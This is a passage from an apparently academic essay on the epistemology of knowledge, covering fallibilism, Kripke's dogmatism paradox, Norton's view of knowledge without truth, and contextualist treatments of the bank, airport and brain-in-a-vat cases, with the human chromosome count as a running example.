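Fallibilists can agree with Lewis that nobody knows her lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are, and say that odds alone never give knowledge. This answer does not help with Climenhaga's author, whose evidence for each claim is ordinary research. In her case, fallibilists must either give up closure for long lists of claims or deny that knowledge requires any particular probability. The second option implies that the author may know her book contains no errors while she should be almost sure it contains some, which Climenhaga reasonably calls absurd.

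Giving up closure is easier to accept. Norton (2025), in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*, appeals to Hume's maxim that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. The evidence strongly supports each of the hundred claims but supports the claim that all are true much less, so a wise person believes each one firmly and the combination less firmly. She can still reason from what she knows, because a deduction from two or three very secure claims adds little risk. But the risks accumulate, so a laboratory that relies on a long chain of accepted results has good reason to test the conclusion directly.

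Infallibilists can keep closure without exceptions, because if a hundred claims each have a probability of 1, so does their conjunction. But they would have difficulty finding a hundred such claims in any empirical science.

### What infallibilists gain and what they pay

Climenhaga lists eight natural ideas about knowledge, including closure and the oddity of concessive sentences, that he thinks infallibilists explain more easily than fallibilists. He does not think any single argument settles the matter.

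Another problem with a probability threshold for knowledge is that knowing something seems different in kind from almost knowing it. If the threshold is 90%, moving from 89% to 90% is a small step, and it is hard to see why it should turn belief into knowledge. Laurence BonJour, whom Climenhaga quotes, asks what could be special about such a "magic" level. Climenhaga also points out that philosophers and scientists who write about probability usually treat what a person knows as part of her evidence. Any claim that is part of her evidence has a probability of 1 on that evidence.

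It seems that someone who knows a claim can reasonably act on it. Suppose that a 90% probability is enough for knowledge, and that she is offered a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true and costs her $10 if it is false. On average she will lose ten cents, since her expected gain is 90 cents (0.9 × $1) and her expected loss is $1 (0.1 × $10). She should refuse the bet, even though she supposedly knows that she would win it. If the threshold is higher, a larger possible loss produces the same result.

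Fallibilists can answer that it is not always reasonable to bet on a claim one knows. Stoutenburg notes that this follows from Brown's account, which allows someone to know a claim even when the remaining risk matters for what she should do. Others tie the threshold for knowledge to what is at stake. Climenhaga concedes that this would explain the link between knowledge and action, but his arithmetic about combining claims applies to their view too.

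The main drawback of infallibilism is that it leaves people with so little knowledge. Climenhaga accepts, for the sake of argument, that only truths about one's own mind and some truths of reason are certain. If so, infallibilism implies that nobody knows what she ate for breakfast. He argues that infallibilism explains so much that we should accept it anyway, and he cites BonJour's suggestion that people claim to know ordinary things because they wrongly think their grounds are conclusive.

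People who say they know what they had for breakfast may think their evidence is conclusive, but scientists routinely say that they know things on grounds they admit could mislead them. Gould did not think the evidence for evolution was conclusive when he called it a fact and asked only for "provisional" assent. If infallibilists are right, nobody knows any established fact in biology or physics, and we cannot use the word "know" to distinguish the accepted count of 46 human chromosomes from a guess. Scientists would need another word for claims that are true and supported by excellent evidence, and they would use it in most of the ways they now use "know".

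### Does knowing something mean ignoring the evidence against it?

One of Climenhaga's eight ideas is that a person who knows something can stop inquiring about it. If so, one might think she can also ignore anything she later hears against it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed this thought into a paradox in a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, and Gilbert Harman made it more widely known in *Thought*. Kripke did not publish a version until 2011.

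Suppose a biologist knows that humans normally have 46 chromosomes. Then it is true that they do, so any evidence against it is misleading. She can work this out, so she knows that any contrary evidence she meets will be misleading. People should disregard evidence they know to be misleading, so it seems to follow that she may disregard all future evidence against 46. But nobody should do that, and if scientists did, science could not correct its mistakes.

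According to Borges (2015), Kripke's published argument was meant to show that this absurd result follows from the view that knowing a claim requires eliminating every possibility in which it is false. But the reasoning about the biologist relies only on the truth of what she knows, not on the strength of her evidence, so fallibilists, who reject that view, have to answer it too.

Harman's answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge, and *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* describes this answer as the standard one. Suppose a biologist knows today that humans have 46 chromosomes, and therefore knows that any contrary evidence would be misleading. Tomorrow, several good laboratories using a new method report 48. Once she has read the reports, her grounds may no longer be good enough for her to know that the number is 46. If so, she also no longer knows that the reports are misleading, and she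 cannot dismiss them on that basis.

A rough calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose her evidence makes it 99% probable that the number is 46, which is odds of 99 to 1. The real probability is much higher, but 99% is easy to work with. Suppose also that the new reports are a thousand times more likely to appear if the number is not 46 than if it is. The odds become 99 to 1,000, and the probability of 46 falls to about 9%. She might still be right and the reports misleading, but it would be unreasonable of her to assume so.

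A biologist in 1950 who believed that humans have 48 chromosomes did not know this, so she would have been wrong from the start to use Kripke's reasoning to dismiss counts of 46. Harman's reply is not needed here, since she had no knowledge to lose. But she would not have noticed the mistake, because the argument looks just as good to someone who only thinks she knows. The Lund researchers who blamed their liver cells when they kept counting 46 reasoned in much the same way, presumably without having thought of the argument. They needed a version of Harman's point about reasons for belief instead of knowledge. Each careful count of 46 weakened their reasons for believing in 48, until at some stage it was no longer reasonable to blame the cells.

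Kripke was not satisfied with Harman's reply, because he had in mind a resolution made in advance. Harman explains why the biologist cannot dismiss the reports after she has read them, but not why she should read them at all. If she knows today that any report against 46 will mislead her, and that reading it might make her lose knowledge, it seems safest to resolve now never to look.

The best answer is that a policy of ignoring contrary evidence protects errors as well as truths. Biologists cannot separate the established facts they know from those they only think they know, so anyone who adopted the policy for one would have the same reason to adopt it for all, including the false ones. Scientists still don't have to examine everything. A scientist can sensibly ignore a weak report because it is very unlikely to be important and reading it would be a poor use of her time. That reason no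 longer holds if stronger reports appear, whereas Kripke's argument, if it worked, would let her ignore those as well.

### Norton's proposal to drop truth

The biologist of 1950 could not have told, by examining her own grounds, that she lacked knowledge. John Norton takes this to show that philosophers should stop requiring truth for knowledge. His argument starts with inductive reasoning, which goes beyond its evidence, as when someone concludes from a sample of cells what is normal for the species. By definition, such reasoning never guarantees its conclusion. Norton also holds that it is the only way to learn contingent facts about the world, those that could have been otherwise. So nobody can ever be completely sure that a scientific claim is true, however strong the evidence. Norton calls this the "opacity of truth". He imagines a "Library of Truth" for every contingent truth of which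 people are certain, and it is empty.

Norton's next premise is that a good definition of knowledge must allow us to say which results of our best science are knowledge, not just that some of them are, "we know not which". If knowledge requires truth, he argues, we can never affirm that a particular result is knowledge, because we can never affirm that it is true. He concludes that scientific knowledge should be whatever has strong support from experience. Some of it will turn out to be false, but he thinks we lose nothing by defining knowledge this way, since strong support is all that anyone has ever had.

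Norton illustrates this with a clock. Someone in a town square sees that the tower clock reads noon and believes that it is noon. The clock may be working, it may have stopped and be showing the wrong time, or it may have stopped and happen to be showing the right time. She has the same good reason for her belief in all three cases. She can check a second clock, but that only gives her more evidence, and the two clocks might share a fault. Philosophers who discuss such stories can say which version is true because they made it up, but in real life she would have only her evidence to go on.

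Norton is right that a geneticist who has assessed the evidence that humans have 46 chromosomes has no further test to run for truth. But this can support the opposite conclusion. The evidence that humans have 46 chromosomes is also the evidence that this statement is true, so the truth requirement gives her nothing extra to do. She can say, on that evidence, that biologists know the number, and she will be right if the number is 46. Norton's argument rules this out only if she must be completely assured of the truth before she can say so, which is an infallibilist requirement. A fallibilist who thinks that inconclusive evidence is enough to know the number can also think that it is enough to say that one knows it.

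This does mean giving up the idea that anyone who knows something can always be sure that she knows it. Norton accepts that this idea fails if knowledge requires truth. For a fallibilist that is not much of a loss. The biologist of 1950 was wrong about the number, and so she was wrong about what she knew.

Ordinary speech also supports keeping truth as a requirement for knowledge. When scientists overturn a claim, people say that their predecessors *thought* they knew it. Buckwalter's participants interpreted "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" this way. The tests in Stanley's paper give mixed results on whether knowledge requires certainty, but clear results that it requires truth.

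Norton could reply that he is proposing that scientists and philosophers attend to something they can assess, not describing how people talk. He says that anyone who dislikes calling false claims knowledge can speak of "beliefs well-supported by experience" instead. As a proposal, this is good advice, because scientists have to examine how well a claim is supported when they decide whether to rely on it. It also fits the case of general relativity, which physicists expect to fail at very small scales but which belongs on any list of what physics has achieved. A defender of the truth requirement can accommodate this case too, by saying physicists know that the theory is accurate within a wide range of conditions, not that it holds everywhere.

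But as a definition of knowledge, the proposal awkwardly implies that biologists in 1950 knew that humans have 48 chromosomes. To explain their mistake, Norton has to add that the claim was well supported but false, which is the distinction the truth requirement was meant to make.

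## How could the standard for knowing a fact rise with the stakes?

Fallibilists, who think people can know things on inconclusive evidence, have trouble saying how good that evidence must be. Contextualists say there is no single answer, because how much the word "know" requires depends on who is using it and why. They argue for this mainly from ordinary conversations, the best known of which are about a bank and an airport.

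### A bank on Friday, a flight to New York

The philosopher Keith DeRose published the bank case in 1992, and Pynn (2016) discusses it at length in *The Intuitive Basis for Contextualism*. On a Friday afternoon, DeRose and his wife drive past their bank, planning to deposit their paychecks, and see long lines inside. Little depends on depositing the money that day, so he suggests coming back on Saturday morning. His wife says the bank may be closed, since many banks close on Saturdays. He answers that he knows it will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and it stays open until noon.

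In the other version, the couple have just written a large check that will bounce, leaving them in serious trouble, if their pay is not in the account by Monday morning. The bank is closed on Sundays. DeRose's wife reminds him of this, points out that banks do change their hours, and asks whether he knows that this one will be open tomorrow. He is as confident as before, but he says that he doesn't know and had better go in and check.

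Suppose the bank does open on Saturday. Then he is right and equally sure in both versions, and has the same evidence, a single visit two weeks earlier. Yet he says in one version that he knows and in the other that he doesn't. Pynn reports that philosophers on both sides of the debate have mostly agreed that each remark sounds true.

In Stewart Cohen's airport case, from a 1999 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007), one person claims to know something and other people deny that he knows it. Mary and John are at the Los Angeles airport, considering a flight to New York, and want to know whether it stops in Chicago. They overhear someone ask a passenger called Smith the same question. Smith checks the itinerary from his travel agent and says he knows that it does. But Mary and John have to meet a very important business contact at the Chicago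 airport. Mary wonders how reliable the itinerary is, since it might contain a misprint or the airline might have changed the schedule at the last minute. They agree that Smith doesn't really know that the plane will stop in Chicago, and they go to ask the airline's agent.

It is hard to say that either party is wrong. If a printed itinerary isn't enough for Smith to know where his flight stops, people know far less than they ordinarily claim to. But if Smith does know, Mary and John should be able to say "Smith knows that it stops in Chicago, but we still need to check", which Cohen finds hard to make sense of. Contextualists conclude that Smith and Mary both speak truly.

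Pynn adds an argument from what it is proper to say. People generally should not say false things, so if a remark is proper and is not a figure of speech, that is some evidence that it is true. There are exceptions. It is true but improper to tell a driver who has run out of gas that there is a filling station around the corner if you know it closed months ago, and a reader who complains that a book took her a million years says something false but proper. Neither of DeRose's remarks seems improper or sounds like exaggeration, which is some evidence that both are true.

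### A claim about a word

Contextualism holds that, for any person S and claim p, the sentence "S knows that p", said in a context c, is true if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S's epistemic position with respect to p meets the standard set by c. S's epistemic position is, roughly, how good her evidence is and how reliably she came by her belief. The context is the speaker's situation, including what the speaker is trying to do, takes for granted and stands to lose.

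Only the standard for knowing varies with the speaker; whether the plane stops in Chicago and what Smith believes do not. When Smith says that he knows, he claims that his position is good enough for ordinary travel plans, while Mary, in denying that he knows, claims that it is not good enough for someone who must make that stop. Both claims are true, just as one person can truly say "I'm hungry" while another truly says "I'm not hungry".

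Since the thesis is about the word "know", it does not imply that Smith stops knowing something when Mary begins to worry. Ichikawa, in *What is Epistemic Contextualism?*, compares "know" with "tomorrow". On Monday "tomorrow" refers to Tuesday and a day later it refers to Wednesday, but no day turns into another. In his simplified model, "know" can stand for two states. One is easy to reach by using one's eyes and trusting other people, while the other requires something like a proof that one's eyes and informants are trustworthy. A person who sees rain falling has the easy state and probably never had the demanding one. If she starts to wonder whether anyone can be sure of anything, "I know that it's raining" becomes false when she says it, but she has not lost anything. Hannon notes that contextualists think there are many standards, not just two.

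Careless versions of the view can sound absurd. Palle Yourgrau imagined a man who says that an animal is a zebra, admits that he can't rule out a cleverly painted mule, and then insists that he did know it was a zebra until someone asked him about mules. DeRose replies that the man should say he didn't know, because once mules have come up, the stricter standard also applies to what he says about his past self. The man may add that the sentence "I know it is a zebra" would have been true if he had said it earlier. Nikola Kompa calls this sort of result unpleasant, and it is cumbersome, but it isn't contradictory.

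### What pushes the standard up

DeRose's wife mentions the important check, which makes a mistake more serious, and she says that banks change their hours, which raises a way he could be wrong. Contextualists think that either can raise the standard, but the bank case does not separate them. They can occur separately, since a couple with a lot at stake might never think about a change of hours, and a couple with nothing at stake might discuss one. It also matters which possibility she mentions. Even in the relaxed conversation she says that lots of banks close on Saturdays, but he can answer that from his visit. He can't answer the suggestion that the bank has changed its hours since then.

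Cohen explains the shift through justification, which comes in degrees. People count as knowing only if they are justified enough. Under his "rule of salience", their reasons must be good enough to rule out the possibilities of error that are salient, or prominent in the conversation. When Mary mentions that Smith's itinerary could contain a misprint, that possibility becomes salient, and Smith cannot rule it out by reading the itinerary.

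DeRose uses Robert Nozick's idea of sensitivity to explain how the standard rises. A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. If someone looks in the refrigerator and sees milk, her belief that there is milk is sensitive, because she would see if there were none. Nozick made sensitivity a condition of knowing. DeRose does not, but he proposes a "Rule of Sensitivity" for conversations, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* quotes. Under this rule, when someone asserts that S knows, or does not know, that p, the standard tends to rise, if necessary, to a level at which S's belief that p must be sensitive to count as knowledge.

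The rule fits DeRose's own bank case badly. If the bank had given up its Saturday hours last week, he would still believe it would be open, because he would still remember his earlier visit. His belief is insensitive in both conversations, so under the rule even his low-stakes claim "I know it'll be open" should have raised the standard too high for him to meet. DeRose says only that the standard *tends* to rise, which avoids the contradiction but leaves it unclear when the rule applies. According to *Skepticism* (2014), the usual objection to theories that make sensitivity a condition of knowledge is that people often count insensitive beliefs as knowledge. DeRose can accept those examples, but he still has to explain why talking about such beliefs does not always raise the standard.

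### Possibilities we may ignore

To Lewis, "he knows, but he might be wrong" sounded like a contradiction, so he defined knowledge as infallible but let context relax the requirement. On his definition, a person S knows that p if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except for those that we are properly ignoring. "We" are the people talking about S, who may or may not include S. *Possibilities Regained* (Piazza and Dolcini, 2020) recasts this as a claim about when a person satisfies the words "knows that p" in a given context.

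For Lewis, a person's evidence is her perceptual experience and memory, and it eliminates any possibility in which these would have been different. When he looks around his study and doesn't see his cat, Possum, he eliminates the possibility that Possum is on the desk in plain view, but not that Possum is shut in a drawer or that a demon has made him invisible. In many conversations Lewis may ignore these possibilities and truly say that he knows the cat is not in the study. If he opens the drawers and finds them empty, he knows it better, because he is ignoring fewer possibilities. The word "every" works the same way in other sentences, as when someone in a bar says that every glass is empty and ignores the glasses elsewhere.

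Lewis gives rules for what people may properly ignore, since they could otherwise gain knowledge very easily by ignoring whatever they liked. Under the Rule of Actuality, nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case. This rule is why, on his account, nobody knows anything false.

Under Lewis's Rule of Belief, a possibility may not be ignored if S gives it, or ought to give it in light of the evidence, a sufficiently high degree of belief. What counts as sufficiently high depends on the stakes, and when a mistake would be disastrous, even a low degree of belief is enough. Jurors about to convict a man must take account of possibilities that would not matter in gossip about him. They may still ignore the possibility that a highly trained dog fired the shot, unless, for example, the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

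Under the Rule of Resemblance, if a possibility strikingly resembles one that we may not ignore, we may not ignore it either. Lewis uses this rule to explain why nobody knows that her lottery ticket will lose. The possibilities in which different tickets win are alike, and one of them is actual, so we may not ignore any of them, whatever the odds. The rule also explains why someone who looks at a stopped clock at 4:39 and reads 4:39 doesn't know the time. She may not ignore the possibility that she looked at 4:22, because the clock would have been in exactly the same condition.

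Other rules let people presume that perception, memory and testimony are working, that a sample is representative, that the best explanation of their evidence is true, and that they can ignore what everyone around them normally ignores. None of these presumptions is allowed if there is a problem in the case at hand. Tjio and Levan had to presume that their sample was representative to conclude anything about human beings from cells taken from four embryos.

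Finally, under the Rule of Attention, people cannot properly ignore a possibility they are attending to, because they are not ignoring it. Lewis also uses this rule against Kripke's argument that people who know something may disregard all evidence against it. If a biologist who knows that humans have 46 chromosomes reads a careful report of 48, the report draws her attention to the possibility that she is wrong, and she loses both her knowledge and her right to disregard the report.

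Unlike the general thesis, Lewis's definition does not require belief. He thinks a timid student can know the answer without being confident enough to believe it.

The Rule of Attention lets anyone undermine a claim to knowledge by mentioning an alternative. If a lawyer mentions a far-fetched alternative in court, the jurors can no longer truly say that they know the defendant did it. Lewis saw this problem and thought the jurors might manage to ignore the suggestion after a while, and that until then there might be no definite answer to whether they knew.

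Michael Blome-Tillmann repairs the account by replacing the Rule of Attention with a Rule of Presupposition, under which people may not ignore a possibility that is compatible with what they are presupposing. To presuppose something is to be disposed to talk as if everyone in the conversation took it for granted. If the lawyer mentions a demon and the jurors carry on talking as if there were no demons, the demon remains incompatible with what they presuppose, so mentioning it does not raise the standard. If the lawyer makes them wonder whether a witness lied, they stop presupposing that the witness was honest, and the standard rises. This rule is much closer to how scientists talk. A geneticist can keep saying she knows the human chromosome number when a visitor suggests that every published photograph might be a forgery, but she may have to stop if her colleagues begin to doubt the method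 that produced the photographs.

### The brain in the vat

Contextualists first developed their view largely to deal with scepticism, the position that people know little or nothing about the world around them. One sceptical argument starts with an imagined brain without a body, floating in a tank of nutrients and stimulated so that its experiences are exactly like yours.

1. You do not know that you are not a brain in a vat.
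2. If you do not know that you are not a brain in a vat, you do not know that you have hands.
3. So you do not know that you have hands.

It is hard to see how you could know that you are not such a brain, because waving your arms gives you only the kind of experience the brain would have too. The conditional premise is also hard to deny, because having hands rules out being a bodiless brain, and people seem to know what obviously follows from what they know. But almost nobody can accept the conclusion, and if it held for hands, it would also hold for everything anyone has learned by looking through a microscope.

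For the contextualist, whether premise 1 is true depends on who is saying it. In an ordinary conversation, where people are ignoring vats, it is false, because by the ordinary standard you know both that you have hands and that you are not a brain in a vat. In the sceptic's conversation it is true, and contextualists explain this differently. According to Cohen, the vat has become salient and your evidence does not rule it out. According to Lewis, you are no longer ignoring the possibility that you are a brain in a vat, and your evidence cannot eliminate it because a brain in a vat would have all your experiences and memories. According to DeRose, your belief that you are not a brain in a vat is insensitive, since you would still hold it if you were one, and by denying that you know it the sceptic raises the standard to a level that only sensitive beliefs meet.

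Premise 2 is true in every conversation. DeRose points out that you are in at least as strong a position to know that you are not a brain in a vat as you are to know that you have hands. So whatever the standard for knowing is, if you don't meet it for the claim that you are not a brain in a vat, you don't meet it for the claim that you have hands either.

The conclusion follows and is true, but only in the sense that "know" has in the sceptic's conversation. It does not conflict with what you mean when you tell someone on the telephone that you know you have hurt your hand. The argument troubles people because they carry its conclusion back into ordinary life without noticing that the standard has changed. Lewis compares this to a shift in what the phrase "what I just said" refers to. If you say "pigs fly", you can then truthfully say "what I just said had fewer than three syllables". But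 if you go on to say "what I just said had fewer than four syllables", that is false, even though fewer than three implies fewer than four, because the phrase now refers to your second remark.

Oddly, this solution implies that people in ordinary conversations count as knowing that they are not brains in vats, though they have no evidence that could show it. Lewis accepts this, but says that nobody can claim such knowledge, because mentioning the vat means no longer ignoring it. DeRose holds instead that ordinary people are in a strong position to deny that they are brains in vats, even though their belief is insensitive. Cogburn and Roland object in *Strong, Therefore Sensitive* that, under conditions they think reasonable, a person can be in a strong position to deny a sceptical hypothesis only if her denial is also sensitive.

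### An exam and a prenatal test

Pynn's main scientific example is a woman called Francois, who follows climate research closely and correctly believes that the Earth's mean temperature will keep rising for the next century. Many people would say that she knows this, because they treat scientific expertise as a source of knowledge. Others might say that she doesn't, because climate scientists admit that their predictions are not entirely certain. According to contextualists, both groups can be right if their conversations have different standards for knowing.

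The accepted human chromosome number can be treated the same way. A student writes in a biology exam that humans normally have 46 chromosomes, which she has read in her textbook. The examiner says that she knows it. He wants to find out whether she has learned the course, so he may properly ignore the possibility that the textbook is wrong. A clinician who must explain a prenatal test to the parents remembers that textbooks once gave the wrong number for thirty years. If a textbook were the only evidence anyone had, she might say that the student doesn't really know. The examiner and the clinician would be judging the same student on the same evidence, and both could be speaking truly.

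The clinician has more than a textbook to rely on. Laboratories can now identify every human chromosome by its bands, and that evidence rules out the mistakes that misled Painter and his successors. She can therefore truly say that she knows the normal number is 46, even by her own strict standard. When the stakes rise, people whose evidence was barely good enough for casual conversation no longer count as knowing, but people with much better evidence still may.

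The clinician may not be able to say that she knows *this* fetus has 46 chromosomes. Suppose the result comes from a screening test on the mother's blood, which relies on DNA fragments that the pregnancy adds to the mother's own, mostly from the placenta. A trainee glances at the result and says, "So we know it's normal." The clinician, who has to advise the parents, may reply that they don't know yet, since the placenta occasionally differs from the fetus, and offer a test on the fetus's own cells. Contextualists can say that she and the trainee are both right.

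### What happens to the fact

Contextualists let the demands on the evidence rise and fall, but the number of human chromosomes doesn't depend on who is asking. "It is a fact that humans normally have 46 chromosomes" has the same truth value in the exam and in the clinic. Biologists in 1950 did not know that the number was 48, however low the standard, because the claim was false. In the contextualist account, unlike Norton's, no amount of support turns a false claim into knowledge.

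A speaker can therefore deny knowledge without denying the fact. Mary can say that it may well be a fact that the plane stops in Chicago, though Smith doesn't know it, but she can't comfortably say "It's a fact that it stops in Chicago, but I don't know whether it does." Calling something a fact asserts it, and listeners expect speakers to have grounds for what they assert. So when the stakes rise, a careful speaker may stop calling a claim a fact, even though the stakes don't change whether it is one.

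Established facts are less straightforward. A claim becomes one when scientists judge its support good enough to rely on, and how much support is enough may depend on what they are relying on it for. A contextualist might say that "established" shifts with context much as "know" does. But that is a separate thesis, and someone can accept the view about "know" without accepting it.

Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne raise a problem that matters for science, where people constantly pass claims on to one another. If a textbook says that biologists know something, readers in other situations will repeat the sentence, perhaps at a standard that the biologists' evidence does not meet. Lewis would have been untroubled, since he doubted that the word "know" matters much in science. He thought the serious business of science is eliminating possibilities and changing one's beliefs accordingly,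 and that "we know that p" is a quick and very sloppy way of reporting which possibilities have been eliminated. A reader with a lot to lose should then ask for the fuller report. The climate panel provides something like it when it describes the evidence and the agreement behind a finding.

### Does it answer the sceptic?

Critics have long complained that contextualists do not engage with scepticism. Richard Feldman points out that the contextualist thesis about the word "know" does not by itself imply that any ordinary claim to know is true. Even if the standard is lower outside philosophy, someone has to show that people meet it. He and Hilary Kornblith add that contextualists misdescribe the sceptic, who argues that people's evidence is too poor to meet even the ordinary standard. Few people would mind falling short of an extraordinary standard, and conceding that they do does not answer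 the sceptic's argument.

Ram Neta's answer in *Contextualism and the Problem of the External World* (2014) is that the sceptic changes what counts as evidence, not how much of it people need. When she raises the possibility that her listeners are brains in vats, they begin to count as evidence only the mental states they would have either way. You can then cite the fact that you seem to see hands, but not the fact that you see them. With so little evidence left, you fail even the ordinary standard for knowing, so the sceptic means what she appears to mean. Her mistake is to think she has discovered how poor people's evidence really is, when what their evidence includes depends on the context. A critic can say that disqualifying most of a person's evidence is just another way of imposing an unusually high standard.

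Ernest Sosa is willing to accept contextualism as a theory of the word "know". He objects that philosophers want to find out whether people know things, and that they learn nothing about this from hearing that people in other contexts speak truly when they say "I know". Similarly, a woman who wonders whether any of her friends are loyal would not be much comforted to hear that other people, who expect less of their friends, speak truly when they call them "loyal".

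Cohen answers that scepticism troubles him because it implies people have been speaking falsely all their lives whenever they said they knew something. Contextualism shows how that could be wrong even if the sceptic's premises are as compelling as they seem, but he does not claim that it proves ordinary claims to know things true.

In an exchange with Cohen in *Contextualism Contested*, Conee (2014) suggests that all philosophical discussion of knowledge may take place in one strict context, in which people ask what anyone "really and truly" knows. If so, philosophers have been talking about the same thing, and contextualism settles none of their disputes. Cohen replies that when philosophers discuss Gettier's examples, they grant that people know all sorts of things, but when they discuss scepticism, they end up denying that people know those same things.

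Feldman, Kornblith and Sosa are right that contextualists have not refuted the sceptic, and Cohen more or less concedes this. On his diagnosis, someone who finds the brain-in-a-vat argument irresistible need not conclude that biologists speak falsely when they say they know the human chromosome number. To show that biologists speak truly, one has to look at their evidence, and contextualism does not help with that.

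### Blind to their own words

If contextualists are right, the sceptic's conclusion does not contradict what people ordinarily say, but it bothers people because they think it does. Contextualists therefore have to hold that competent speakers misunderstand the word "know", a condition Hawthorne calls semantic blindness. Stephen Schiffer finds it implausible that we could get so "bamboozled by our own words". He argues that if "know" carried a hidden reference to a standard, speakers would know they were referring to one.

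DeRose thinks that the blindness is a problem for every theory of what "know" means. If people were asked whether the sceptic's conclusion contradicts an ordinary claim to know, some would say yes and others no, so many of them are wrong about what "know" means, whichever theory is correct.

Cohen replies with an analogy to "flat". Pointing out smaller and smaller bumps can make a competent speaker worry that nothing is really flat and that she has been speaking falsely about tables and roads for years. She has not been speaking falsely, because how smooth a flat thing must be depends on the conversation. A table may be flat when people are laying it for dinner but not when they are setting up a delicate experiment on it. So people can adjust their use of a word to the context without realizing it. Thomas Hofweber gives the example of "August is a summer month", which is true only relative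 to the northern hemisphere, though many who say it never notice this.

These comparisons are imperfect because the blindness in them is easy to cure. Once someone points out the southern hemisphere, everybody agrees about August, and two people who disagree over whether Kansas is flat soon find that they meant different things. But when philosophers explain that "know" works this way, many people, including other philosophers, still insist that the sceptic and the ordinary speaker disagree. Cohen admits the difference and suggests that we value knowledge in a way that we don't value flatness, and therefore dislike hearing that we have plenty of it only because the standard is low. This might explain why the theory disappoints people, but not why they fail to see that it is true.

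Speakers make mistakes on every theory, so showing that they do would not be decisive. The contextualists' evidence is a more serious problem. Their case rests on the judgment that DeRose speaks truly in both conversations, which they explain by saying that speakers are responding to a shift in the standard. Conee remarks that this requires a delicate balance, in which speakers grasp the shift well enough to adjust what they say but cannot recognize it when someone describes it to them. Contextualists rely on one set of ordinary judgments about "know" and discard another, and they need a reason to trust the first set rather than the second.

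### "Know", "tall" and "every"

Jason Stanley argues that "know" does not behave like the words contextualists compare it to. "Tall" and "flat" come in degrees, so one person can be very tall and one road flatter than another. People do say they know something very well, but "very" does not seem to measure a degree of knowing there. Justification does come in degrees, as Cohen says, but the amount needed for knowledge might still be fixed at a single level. Stanley also argues that "know" does not resemble words like "I" and "here", or relational words like "enemy".

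These observations count against particular comparisons. The linguist Barbara Partee agrees that "know" is unlike "tall", but suggests looking for a better model. Lewis had already used one, "every", which does not come in degrees but still covers different things in different conversations. Peter Ludlow searched the web for phrases that accompany "know" and found people saying that they know things "by objective standards" or "with some certainty". He takes these phrases as signs that the word has room for a standard, but they might equally well add information that is not part of the word's meaning.

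Hawthorne's related objection is harder to answer by comparing "know" with a different word. When a listener misunderstands a word that depends on context, the speaker can easily clarify. Someone who called Kansas flat and then hears about a small rise ahead can say she meant that there are very few mountains. The same is true of words like "every". In Conee's example, a committee chair announces that everyone is present, and a pedant objects that the Pope is not. The chair can reply that he meant everyone on the committee. But if Mary challenged Smith about his itinerary, he would be unlikely to say "I only meant that I know it by the standards of ordinary travellers." He would admit that he wasn't sure, or insist that he did know. So the comparison with "every" answers Stanley's point about degrees but does not explain why speakers so rarely clarify what they meant by "know".

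Conee also questions whether the bank and airport cases require a change in the meaning of "know." People usually judge whether a banknote is genuine with a quick look, sometimes inspect it more carefully, and occasionally use a machine, but "genuine" means the same throughout. By the same reasoning, a clinician who orders a second test may only be checking more carefully whether the same standard is met.

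Conee also compares the puzzle about scepticism to a dispute over a painting. An expert found Jackson Pollock's fingerprint in the paint and declared the work genuine, while an art institute concluded that Pollock did not paint it. Conee wavered between the two conclusions, but nobody would explain this by saying that "by Pollock" changes its meaning. Cohen replies that people who waver about the painting lack ordinary information that would presumably settle the matter, whereas the sceptic and her opponent may agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to say that someone knows. That is a fair reason to take contextualism more seriously for "know" than for "by Pollock", but it does not show that contextualism is true. The case for contextualism also depends on whether ordinary speakers judge these conversations as DeRose and Cohen expect, and on whether contextualism explains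 those judgments better than its rivals do.

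## Does knowledge depend on the stakes, or only our talk about it?

Contextualists rely on conversations in which people seem right to claim knowledge when little is at stake and to deny it when much is. Many philosophers accept this observation but deny that the word "know" sets a higher standard for speakers with more at stake. Experiments since 2010 on whether ordinary people talk this way have produced conflicting results.

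### A stranger outside the bank

In DeRose's bank case, the man who says "I know" is both the speaker and the subject, the person whose knowledge is in question, so the case cannot show whose stakes matter. Jackson separates the two roles in *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?* Bill sees a long line at the bank on Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, since nothing depends on his check. A stranger, Hannah, asks him whether the bank will be open then. He says he knows it will, because he was there on a Saturday a couple of months ago. Hannah has a large payment due and must deposit her check before Monday. She also remembers the bank being open on a Saturday two months ago, but she wants to be sure. She tells her friend Sarah that Bill doesn't know.

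As with Smith and Mary at the airport, contextualists say that Bill and Hannah both speak truly. Invariantists say that "know" requires the same thing whoever is speaking, so one of the two must be wrong. Subject-sensitive invariantists, who include Stanley, Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath and, more tentatively, Hawthorne, say that Hannah is wrong. In their view, whether Bill knows depends partly on what he would lose by being mistaken, which is very little. Hannah has the same evidence but does not know, because she would lose a lot. Classic invariantists deny that anyone's stakes affect whether they know, so a two-month-old memory is good enough for both of them or for neither.

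John MacFarlane's relativism adds a third role, the person who assesses what someone has said. According to MacFarlane, "know" means the same for everyone, but whether a knowledge attribution is true depends on the assessor's situation. Bill's remark is true when assessed from his situation but false when assessed from Hannah's. If Bill found out that evening that his own check was urgent, he should take his remark back as false, whereas a contextualist would have him say that it was true when he made it.

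Jonathan Schaffer's contrastivism holds that people always know one thing rather than another. Bill may know that the bank will be open on Saturday rather than closed every Saturday, but not that it will be open rather than closed under new hours that began last week. Stakes matter only when they bring a new alternative into the conversation. If the bank does open on Saturday, the theories give these verdicts:

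| Theory | Bill: "I know it will be open" | Hannah: "Bill doesn't know" | Bill: "Hannah's evidence is good enough for her to know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | True | True | True |
| Subject-sensitive invariantism | True | False | False |
| Relativism | True for Bill, false for Hannah | False for Bill, true for Hannah | True for Bill, false for Hannah |
| Contrastivism | True if he can rule out the alternatives he has in mind | True if he can't rule out the ones she has in mind | True if she can rule out the alternatives he has in mind |
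| Classic invariantism | True if an old memory meets the one standard | False if it does | True if it does |

### Knowing and acting

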